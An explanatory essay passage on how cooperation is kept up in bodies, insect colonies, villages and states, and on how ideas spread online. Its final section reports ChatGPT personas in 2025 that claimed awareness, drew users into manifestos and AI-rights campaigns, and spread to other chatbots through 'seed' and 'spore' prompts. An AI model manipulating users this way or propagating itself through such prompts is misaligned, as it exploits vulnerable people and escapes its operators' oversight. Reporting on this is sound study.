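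Enforcement doesn't always appear when a group needs it. A host whose microbes compete inside it might do better if it stopped unrelated strains from mixing, because the microbes would then evolve to cooperate. But that benefit would take many generations to appear, and selection favours only traits that bring an immediate benefit. Leaf-cutter ants remove foreign strains from the fungus they farm, but West and colleagues attribute this to an immediate benefit, since incompatible strains reduce the harvest. Any long-term effect on cooperation is a by-product. This is evidence against Millidge's view that competition creates its own supports, at least where those supports would help only later.

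### Cancer and the number of parts

Cancer is the usual way cooperation between cells fails. Cells acquire mutations as they divide, and some mutations make a cell multiply when it should stop or survive when it should die. Selection then favours that cell's descendants over their neighbours inside the body, even though they may all die when the body does.

The risk of cancer should increase with the number of cells. Suppose a small animal has a 10% chance of getting cancer during its life, and a larger one has 100 times as many cells, each with the same risk. The larger animal's chance of avoiding cancer would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. For its overall risk to stay at 10%, each cell would have to be about 100 times less likely to become cancerous. An elephant weighs around 200,000 times as much as a mouse and lives far longer, yet most elephants don't die of cancer. The epidemiologist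 Richard Peto drew attention to this puzzle in the 1970s.

Large animals must therefore have better defences. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues reported that elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps to stop or kill cells with damaged DNA, while humans have one from each parent. Elephant cells were more likely than human cells to die after radiation damaged them. Bowhead whales seem to rely more on repairing their DNA accurately. George Butler and colleagues found in 2025 that larger species still get somewhat more cancer, but the increase is tiny compared with the increase in cell numbers.

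Bodies need more protection as they grow because a single rogue cell can kill the whole animal. But in a beehive, one worker who lays a few eggs does little harm, and extra workers help police the others. Bourke adds that each worker in a larger colony has less chance of becoming the next queen, and so less reason to try. So whether growth makes cooperation harder depends on how much damage one cheat can do and whether new members help restrain the others.

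An ordinary tumour dies with its host, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a few cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become evolving lineages in their own right. The dog tumour spreads mainly through mating and is thousands of years old. The devils' tumours spread through bites and are usually fatal. Starting each body from one cell protects the next generation from its parents' tumours, but not from tumours caught from other animals. Like a meme that passes between strangers, a transmissible tumour doesn't depend on its host having offspring.

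### Villages that manage a common resource

A shared fishery or pasture creates a similar problem for people. Each user gains by taking more, but all lose if the resource runs out. Some communities have managed such resources themselves for centuries, though many scholars used to assume that only private ownership or government control could prevent overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had tried managing their own resources and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

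Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies. They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and noted which principles each case met, splitting three of the eight into two parts. Many case studies didn't mention every principle, so the totals differ from row to row:

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
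|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Someone monitors use and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
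| Penalties that increase with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Ten of the 28 failed cases had monitors, but only one of nine failures had monitors who answered to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with paid guards. In one, the households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid them, and people were beginning to take too much timber.

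Frank's model suggests why this matters. In it, group members who are slightly stronger or richer than the rest take over most of the policing, because it uses up a smaller fraction of what they have. A village whose richest family guards the forest may get its rules enforced without much sacrifice, but it also needs some way to stop that family from taking whatever it wants.

These comparisons can't show that the principles caused the successes. Communities whose members trust each other may find it easier to write good rules and to look after a forest. Causation can also run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, probably because villagers hired them in response. Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it.

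Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) later examined combinations of principles in 69 cases and found that the importance of some principles depended on the resource. Clear rules about membership were more important for fish that move around, and monitoring was more important for forests and irrigation. A fair balance between work and reward was important for all of them, as were rules that fitted local conditions. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) ran randomised trials in six countries, introducing community monitoring in 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource. The trials provide much better evidence of cause and effect, but they tested only one principle over about a year.

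### Keeping would-be chiefs in their place

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that people policed each other long before they had written rules. Chimpanzee groups have dominant males, whereas many nomadic hunter-gatherers have no chiefs and share meat widely. He argued that some people in these bands still want to dominate, but the rest act together to stop them. They begin with mockery or disobedience, move on to shunning or expelling the offender, and in extreme cases kill him.

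Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Richard Lee found that people routinely insulted the meat a successful hunter brought home, so that he wouldn't think of himself as their superior. Lee also recorded a case in which a community joined together to kill a man who had murdered several people. Hunting weapons probably made such control easier, since people with poisoned arrows could kill even a strong man in his sleep. This fits Millidge's condition that power must be roughly equal for a coalition to restrain a bully.

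It is less certain that most of our ancestors lived this way. Boehm relied on descriptions of recent peoples, and not all foragers are egalitarian. On the north-west coast of North America, fishing societies with rich salmon runs had hereditary nobles and slaves. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that ancient foraging societies probably varied just as much. If so, the control Boehm described depends partly on nobody being able to store or monopolise food, and it may weaken when someone can.

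*ProSocial World's Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 17* goes further than Boehm's evidence requires and calls human evolution "a full-fledged major transition" because our ancestors suppressed competition within their groups. West and colleagues disagree, because human groups still have plenty of internal conflict and their members don't depend on one particular group to reproduce. They are clearly right by their definition, since a person can leave one village and raise children in another, while a liver cell can't leave its body and reproduce elsewhere.

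### How far the comparison goes

Bodies, colonies and villages that last all have ways to limit who belongs, tie members' gains to the success of the whole, and stop those who cheat anyway. Villagers can also argue about their rules. In the irrigation communities of Taos, New Mexico, farmers normally receive water in proportion to their land, but in a drought they change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive. Meiosis is fair in a simpler sense, since it gives each gene copy the same odds of being passed on, regardless of need.

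The examples are also a biased sample. Bourke points out that lineages destroyed by internal conflict wouldn't be around to observe. The success of animals therefore shows that large-scale cooperation can last, but not how many attempts failed. Ostrom's study had a similar weakness because it drew heavily on communities that had lasted. The later review improves on this by including failures, though a community that never organised at all would probably not have attracted a researcher.

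A stable whole also doesn't have to be good for its parts. A body kills billions of its own cells every day, and elephants are protected from cancer partly because their bodies kill damaged cells that might never have become cancerous. Honeybee workers eat their sisters' eggs. We don't need to worry about a cell's rights, but a state that treated people the way a body treats its cells would be monstrous. The egalitarian bands Boehm describes also relied on public humiliation and sometimes on execution. Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment implies that people may enforce a harmful custom as readily as a useful one.

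Cooperation within a group can also make the group more dangerous to others. Frank describes a theory by the biologist Richard Alexander that human societies limited competition among their own members because this helped them defeat other groups. In Alexander's view, even monogamy may have served this purpose by giving more young men a chance to marry, which reduced conflict among the people a society needed as warriors.

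## Historical evidence on competition between human groups

Alexander's theory that societies limit conflict at home in order to defeat their neighbours goes back at least to Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection". Muir could test a similar idea on hens by breeding from some whole cages and rejecting others. Researchers studying human societies have to infer causes from records of which groups grew, split or disappeared, and those records rarely include the reasons.

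### How customs spread between groups

Boyd and Richerson developed Darwin's idea into a theory of how customs spread, which they call cultural group selection. Punishment can stabilise harmful norms as well as useful ones, so neighbouring groups may end up with very different customs. Competition between the groups could then favour the useful ones. A norm spreads when groups that hold it win wars or grow faster than others, when people leave less successful groups to join them, or when outsiders imitate them. The theory avoids the usual objection that cooperators lose out within their own group, as long as the group punishes cheats.

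Groups can compete without violence. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's account of early Christianity, in which it grew from about 1,000 people in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350. Stark argued that Christians survived two great plagues at higher rates because they cared for one another, and that they had more children partly because they banned the killing of infant girls. But he calculated the totals by assuming a starting number and a steady growth rate of 40% per decade. They show that ordinary growth could have produced a Christian empire, but not which customs were responsible.

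### Why culture keeps groups distinct

Selection between groups requires the groups to differ, and migration tends to remove differences. A woman who marries into another tribe brings her genes, but her children may grow up with their father's language and customs. Conformity and punishment also push newcomers towards local norms. So migration can mix two groups' genes while leaving their customs distinct.

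Biologists measure such differences with a number called *F*<sub>ST</sub>, here just *F*, which is the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of people and 1 if everyone within a group is alike but the groups differ. A trait that benefits the group but puts its bearers at a disadvantage within it can spread if

group's gain / individual's loss > (1 − *F*)/*F*

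The gain is how much a group's average fitness rises as the trait goes from absent to universal. If each cooperator loses *c* in fitness and adds *b* to the total fitness of a large group, the gain is *b* − *c* and the loss is *c*. The condition then becomes *Fb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *F* in place of relatedness.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared neighbouring countries' answers to the World Values Survey with published genetic differences between neighbouring populations. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, gives the thresholds that follow from their median figures:

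| | *F* implied by the threshold | Gain needed for each unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.066 | 14.15 |
| Genes | 0.003 | 311.5 |

To spread, a custom that made its followers 1% less successful than others in their group would have to make the whole group about 14% more successful. A gene with the same disadvantage would have to make the group more than four times as successful, which is hard to imagine.

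These thresholds depend heavily on which groups are compared. Samuel Bowles, who thinks genetic group selection was possible among Ice Age foragers, used a genetic *F* of 0.076, which would lower the genetic threshold to about 12. Bell and colleagues doubt that neighbouring populations ever differed that much. The cultural threshold can also be much higher. When ethnic groups within the same country are compared, only about 1–2% of the variation in survey answers about norms lies between groups, so the gain would have to be 49 to 99 times the loss.

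The formula also assumes that cooperating has the same cost and benefit whatever other people do. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, show that when payoffs depend on how common a behaviour is, a higher *F* can help or hinder customs that benefit the group. They suggest, for example, that trade may favour generosity to outsiders, since they have goods the group lacks or can help when its harvest fails.

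### Centuries in New Guinea

A large *F* shows only that cultural group selection is possible. In "Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?" (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tried to estimate how fast it could work. They used anthropologists' reports from New Guinea, where small groups had fought one another until colonial governments stopped them. Depending on the region, between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per generation. Most members of defeated groups survived and took refuge with other groups, so a group could die out culturally without a massacre. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

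A simple calculation shows how such a figure could arise. Suppose a custom fully protects groups from disappearing, 10% of the groups without it disappear every generation (25 years), and all surviving groups are equally likely to split and fill the gaps. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. The custom takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If 20% disappear each generation, it takes about 500 years. Real customs don't protect groups completely, so they would take longer to spread.

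The reports covered few societies over short periods. They are much better evidence that groups disappeared than that particular customs saved the others. If the estimate is roughly right, group extinction is too slow to explain changes within a lifetime and could easily fail to remove a harmful idea that spreads in a decade. Imitation and migration can work faster because they don't require a group to collapse.

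### Whom Kenyan herders help

If competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to help strangers who share their culture. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this among four herding ethnic groups in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, then calculated *F*, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. *F* ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within an ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups.

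Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another people. According to the fitted model, raising *F* from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would endorse cooperating. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

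Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of geographical distance, but distance and cultural difference were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. The measure of cultural difference was also coarse, because everyone asked about a stranger from an unspecified other ethnic group got the same average *F*. Much of the result therefore reflects people favouring their own ethnic group. Competition over many generations might explain that, but so might resentment of neighbours who recently stole their cattle.

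One argument for cultural group selection comes from raiding among the Turkana. In one part of Turkana, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Elders try to negotiate peace and would presumably prefer a norm against all raiding. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples and discourage raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million and most of whom a herder will never meet. If people adopted whatever norms benefited them, it would be odd for protection from raids to stop at the cultural boundary.

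The Rendille are an exception, as they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, even though that clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberately arranged this cooperation, so people can cooperate across a cultural boundary when they have a strong enough reason.

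### War and the growth of states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues applied the theory to much larger groups. They modelled Africa, Europe and Asia as squares 100 kilometres wide and gave each farming square its own small state. A state could acquire "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that help very large numbers of people work together, such as professional bureaucracies. These traits took resources to maintain, so states easily lost them. But having more of them, or more territory, made a state more likely to win wars, and a defeated square sometimes adopted the winner's traits.

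In the simulation, military technology such as chariots and cavalry started next to the Eurasian steppe, where nomads rode horses, and gradually spread. It made victories more decisive and defeated squares more likely to change culture. The simulated empires appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China and only later in places like western Europe. Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when these states existed, compared with 16% for a version without the spread of military technology. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical analysis, again found that both factors in its title predict where large societies developed.

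This is a good fit for such a simple model, but the comparison used maps of territory and included no data on cooperation. An empire held together by terror would count the same as one whose citizens trusted each other. The model also assumes that ultrasocial traits help win wars, so its success isn't independent evidence that they do. Horses might instead have helped a few ruthless rulers conquer large areas, with bureaucracies developing later to collect taxes.

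The psychologist Steven Pinker criticised this kind of theory more broadly in his 2012 essay "The False Allure of Group Selection". He argued that an empire grows rather than leaving copies of itself as an organism does, and that people alter its institutions deliberately, so calling its success natural selection adds little to ordinary history. He also argued that people who die for their group may have been coerced or manipulated by others who benefit, and need not have evolved a willingness to sacrifice themselves.

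The point about copying is weaker if the replicators are customs. An empire needn't reproduce for its tax system to spread to a conquered province, and Lewontin's conditions allow deliberate changes. Customs are also heritable enough for some purposes. In 1995 Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies and found that family and kinship traits closely followed language groups, as one would expect if people inherited them from a common ancestral culture. Pinker's point about coercion is harder to answer. Turkana warriors who behave like cowards in a raid can expect their age-mates to beat and fine them, so their courage is partly a response to punishment. Cultural group selection can explain why that punishment exists, but the theory works equally well whether a group wins because its members are generous or because they are afraid.

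### Coding the past

Turchin and others later built Seshat, a database that records features of past societies century by century. Using 414 societies from the last 10,000 years, they reported in 2018 that population, territory, government, writing and other features tend to rise together, so a single scale of complexity captures about three-quarters of the variation. In 2022 they tested 17 possible causes of increases on this scale. Agriculture and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, best predicted later increases.

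*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity were more common than decreases, but that societies sometimes shrank when they failed to develop institutions suited to new conditions. Turchin and colleagues point out that Western Europe gradually lost much of its professional administration after Rome fell.

Much of this evidence depends on one database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. An error in how researchers code missing information there could therefore affect most of these works, and one such error led to a retraction.

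In a popular application of cultural group selection, the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others proposed that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helps strangers trust each other, so societies with such beliefs could grow larger and outcompete the rest. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Patrick Savage, Turchin and others reported in *Nature* that belief in such gods usually appeared after societies had already become large, typically with around a million people. If so, the belief is very unlikely to have caused the growth.

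Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that 61% of the data points on moralizing gods were missing, mostly for smaller societies, and that the analysis had counted them as evidence that people had no such beliefs. When Beheim's group used only the known cases, or estimated the missing values with standard methods, the order reversed and belief in these gods came first. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021.

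The reversal doesn't prove Norenzayan right. Small societies without writing leave few records of their beliefs, and the ones with records may be unusual. Whitehouse's team later revised the data and again found no sign that moralizing religion drove the growth of societies. Their results suggested that warfare and agriculture did. It is safest to conclude that the records don't yet show whether moralizing religion came before or after that growth. Military technology is better suited to this kind of analysis because iron weapons, unlike beliefs, survive in the ground.

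### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled the connection between cooperation and war in "The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War" (2007). Each person in the simulation was either altruistic or selfish towards their own group and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists made sacrifices to help their group. Hostile people missed the gains from peaceful trade and made war more likely. People who were both altruistic and hostile did the fighting, and a group with more of them was more likely to win and take the losers' territory.

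In simulations by Choi and Bowles, under conditions they thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread without the other. Altruists lost out to selfish members of their own group unless wars were frequent enough to favour groups with many altruists, and hostility to outsiders started those wars. Most of the time, the simulated populations were either generous within their groups and often at war, or selfish within their groups and trading peacefully with outsiders.

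That result depends on the assumption that altruism mainly helps groups to fight. If altruism were equally useful for digging canals or surviving droughts, it could spread with less war. Handley and Mathew cite evidence that stronger competition between firms, which is not lethal, increased cooperation within them. The simulation also treats both traits as genetic, so it requires larger genetic differences between groups than usually exist. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* adds that such theories assume conflict between groups is uniquely intense in humans, when it is similar in chimpanzees.

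This evidence suggests that cooperation has often won within groups while aggression continued between larger ones. When a conqueror unites a hundred feuding villages, the villagers may stop killing each other, but their ruler can then send them all to fight the next kingdom. The change may still reduce violence overall. The historian Ian Morris estimates that 10–20% of people in Stone Age societies died violently, compared with 1–2% in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. The older figure is disputed because it relies on a few burial sites and on recent peoples who may not be typical of Stone Age societies. Even if Morris is right, average death rates don't capture the risk that larger groups could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, far more than any feud between villages could.

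### When the groups are few and alike

Cultural group selection works best with many groups that differ and sometimes fail. If ten of a hundred villages collapse in each generation, a harmful custom will probably be more common in the collapsed villages than in the survivors, and the effects of chance will average out over the generations. With three superpowers, one war could decide which customs survive, and the winner might owe its victory to geography or luck. A single world culture would have no others to compete with, so its norms would change only through what happened inside it.

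The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world has already moved dangerously far in that direction. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024) and many blog posts, he distinguishes practices that a person or firm can change alone from norms that a whole society shares. He thinks firms still evolve well because there are many of them and bad ones go bankrupt, but shared norms need competition between whole cultures. A few centuries ago the world had a huge number of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. Since then, they have merged into nations and increasingly into a single elite culture, while wealth and peace have let cultures survive their mistakes. Conditions also change faster, and activists deliberately change norms more often. Hanson concludes that shared norms now drift away from what would let a society last, and his main example is the fall in birth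 rates below the level needed to replace the population.

Hanson's premise that cultures are becoming more alike is only partly right. Surveys of 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 found that values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. But birth rates have fallen in countries with very different values, which supports his narrower claim. Vallinder also mentions a worry that global elites are converging on similar policies, such as in the response to COVID-19. In early 2020, no country allowed trials that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, though such trials might have produced answers sooner.

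A different reply is that norms don't drift blindly when groups stop dying, because people can see that an institution is failing and copy a better one, as new nations do when they borrow from successful countries' constitutions. Hanson would answer that people copy whoever is rich and admired, and a society can remain rich and admired for several generations while its population shrinks. That is plausible, but it also means that evidence for drift will emerge slowly. Falling birth rates may also have causes that later generations can fix.

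An adaptive culture may not be worth wanting. A norm that lowers a culture's birth rate reduces its fitness but may give women far better lives, and the peasant cultures Hanson describes were adaptive partly because the alternative was starvation. Hanson can fairly respond that people who value equality or free inquiry should care whether anyone will still hold those values in 300 years. He expects that insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, may eventually replace the present majority. Vallinder notes that these groups have grown quickly because they have high birth rates and keep most of their children in the faith, but that a 2022 assessment found growth may be slowing for some of them.

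Even if Hanson is right about the problem, restoring the old competition would be a terrible remedy, because it worked by letting whole societies fail. Europe after the fall of Rome offers a partial alternative. Vallinder describes the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that rulers competed to attract skilled people, and that thinkers persecuted in one state could move to another while still writing to colleagues across the continent in Latin. People could compare ways of running a society and leave a bad one without waiting for it to collapse. But Europe's rulers also fought each other for centuries, so it is hard to tell how much of its progress came from competing for talent and how much from preparing for war.

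## Ideas and AI personas that spread online

The estimate from New Guinea is that a useful custom takes at least 500 years to spread if it spreads only as groups without it disappear. A post on social media can reach a million people in a day, and the platform records every share. Social media is therefore a natural place to test the claim that faster copying favours aggressive ideas, but most studies only compare posts on the same platform. They show what people share there, not whether a slower medium would have favoured something else.

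### False news

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published the best-known of these studies in 2018. They tracked about 126,000 cascades of stories on Twitter (now X) between 2006 and 2017, using stories that fact-checking organisations had rated true or false. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. After adjusting for differences between accounts, they found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts from the data didn't change the conclusion.

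False stories can spread well and still be rare. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found only 4,888 shares of known fake stories in 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000. Fake stories averaged 27.3 shares each, while the articles debunking them averaged 7.1. In the epidemic model, much depends on whether corrections spread as fast as the ideas they correct, and in this study they did not. The researchers may have missed debunks published outside *Le Monde*, the newspaper whose list of stories they used.

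Vosoughi and his co-authors also reported that false stories passed through longer chains of people than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, asked whether this was only because false cascades were bigger. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape disappeared, though differences remained for some other kinds of content, such as videos and petitions. They conclude that true and false news spread in much the same way, except that false news is more infectious. In the epidemic model that means a higher β, so their result does not contradict the main finding.

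Researchers have to reconstruct the chains partly by inference, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster and don't show who saw the story from whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

Whether a story is true also doesn't determine whether it is aggressive. A made-up story about a shark on a flooded motorway may harm nobody, while a true story can stir up hatred.

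### Outrage and political opponents

In 2017, William Brady and colleagues came closer to measuring aggression by counting words with both moral and emotional content, such as "hate", in more than 500,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. If the effect compounds, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

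Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged this in 2021. They found that Brady's model predicted retweets in other collections of tweets no better than an absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. With enough noisy data, almost any feature of a tweet can seem to matter. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled many datasets and still found an effect, though a smaller one of just over 10% per word.

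Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, partly replicated Brady's result with 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Moral-emotional words went with 10–17% more shares for news outlets and 5–10% more for politicians. Words that referred to the other political side, such as the name of one of its politicians, had a much larger effect. These are the changes in shares for each extra word:

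| Accounts | Platform | Word for own side | Word for other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal media | Twitter | +10% | +46% |
| Liberal media | Facebook | 0% | +57% |
| Conservative media | Twitter | +23% | +29% |
| Conservative media | Facebook | +37% | +35% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | −25% | +113% |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +2% | +58% |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | −15% | +180% |
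| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +20% | +65% |

Across all eight sets of accounts, each word referring to the opposing political side was associated with about 67% more shares. These words had a larger effect than words referring to the account's own side in every set except conservative media on Facebook, where the two had about the same effect.

The study counted all mentions of opponents, whether or not they were insulting. One of the most shared posts from liberal media announced that President Trump had been impeached, which was major news however anyone felt about him. But mentions of the other side also predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook, and in liberal media each mention was associated with more than three times as many of them. So hostility probably explains a good part of the effect, though Rathje and colleagues can't say how much, because they observed posts without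 changing any.

Which posts spread also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examined posts around the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side usually predicted engagement best, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important just after a crisis involving its leader. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* had looked for similar changes around Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. People seem to share whatever helps their group at the time, which sometimes includes kindness towards its members.

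### What people prefer and what the ranking selects

A platform's software decides which posts people see, usually by predicting what they will click on, reply to or share. A post's popularity may therefore reflect the ranking as much as readers' preferences. Recent experiments tried to separate the two influences.

For a 2025 paper, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users posts from their own ranked feeds and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking chose. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, though users might then have seen fewer views they disagreed with.

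Ranked and unranked feeds deliver posts at the same speed, so speed can't explain that difference. The ranking rule changes which posts do well, much as Muir changed which hens bred by selecting whole cages. People who blame fast media for angry politics may be objecting to the ranking rule, which a company could change.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested how hostile political posts affect readers. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds on X for ten days. It moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down for some volunteers and up for others. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers estimated that a change of this size would normally take about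 three years in the United States. The change is small, though, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

A larger experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, had a different result. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one made them use X more and shifted some of their political opinions to the right, but didn't measurably increase their dislike of the other party. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect on opinions, apparently because they kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced them to. Removing the cause of a bad influence may therefore not undo its effects.

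### Do aggressive ideas fade later?

If aggressive replicators dominate only temporarily, aggressive ideas should lose ground to milder ones once they run short of new people to spread to. True stories disappear from the news as quickly as false rumours, so a rumour that dies out within a week doesn't support this prediction. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow an aggressive idea and a mild rival through the same population for years.

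The available long-run data don't show the predicted decline. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found that incivility in tweets by members of Congress rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019, and that uncivil tweets won more likes and retweets. A decade might be too short to see the decline, or new topics and new users might keep supplying fresh hosts. In 2024, Michele Avalle and colleagues analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, beginning with the Usenet discussion groups of the early internet, and found similar patterns of toxic language throughout. This counts against the idea that faster media have steadily made people nastier, but it doesn't support a rise followed by a fall either.

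Counting shares may also mislead, just as counting free viruses would have in the λ experiment. Shares measure how much an idea circulates. Researchers would have to ask people repeatedly to learn how many of them hold it.

### Are ideas copied at all?

A retweet copies a post exactly, but the belief a reader forms from it may not be an exact copy. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly rebuild ideas instead of copying them. *Memetics Criticisms*, a list of objections with replies from a defender of memetics, quotes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's example of the cricketer Don Bradman. Sterelny's idea of Bradman might match his father's exactly, but he would have built it from many conversations with his father and others. The idea therefore has no single ancestor, unlike a gene, which descends from an identifiable copy in one parent.

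The defender replies that genes don't always have one ancestor either, because chromosomes exchange pieces when eggs and sperm form, and the break can fall in the middle of a gene. That is true, but each piece still comes from an identifiable parent, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that selection needs differences between versions to carry over to the next ones, which doesn't require a single ancestor. An idea blended from several sources can meet this condition if it resembles them.

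Sperber's point still matters for explaining why ideas look alike. If a thousand people tell similar ghost stories, they may have copied them from one another, or the same fears may have led them to similar stories without any copying.

Steven Pinker's objection that people design culture deliberately doesn't rule out selection. In the defender's example, engineers designed both the VHS and Betamax video formats, and competition in the market decided which survived. Selection explains less when designers can usually predict what will succeed, because their intentions then explain most of the result. Pinker also complains that memetics has produced little science since 1976. The defender concedes that it never took off under that name, though researchers study the same processes under the name "cultural evolution".

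### Personas that people passed on

In 2025 some users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began to say that they had awakened a conscious being inside it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, or personas, including the usual helpful assistant. Some of the new ChatGPT personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and their users posted the texts online.

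Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, traced the spread of AI personas she called Spiral Personas. She found almost no examples before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the beginning of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. She suspects that an update to the model on 27 March caused the increase. In her typical case, the user first announces on Reddit that the chatbot has awakened, and posts mostly written by the chatbot replace those about the user's earlier interests. The pair then start a project, such as a forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports a project in about 30% of cases.

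Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, and "spores" are longer files for restoring a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, a later model, and about half of them worked. This is the best evidence for copying, since text from one conversation produced similar behaviour in another, though the trial was informal and Lopez knew what she was looking for.

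The rest of the evidence is weaker. Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She later said she had recorded 115 cases, and guessed the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Her sample couldn't include people who kept their personas private. She reports that heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among those affected, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much these raise the risk.

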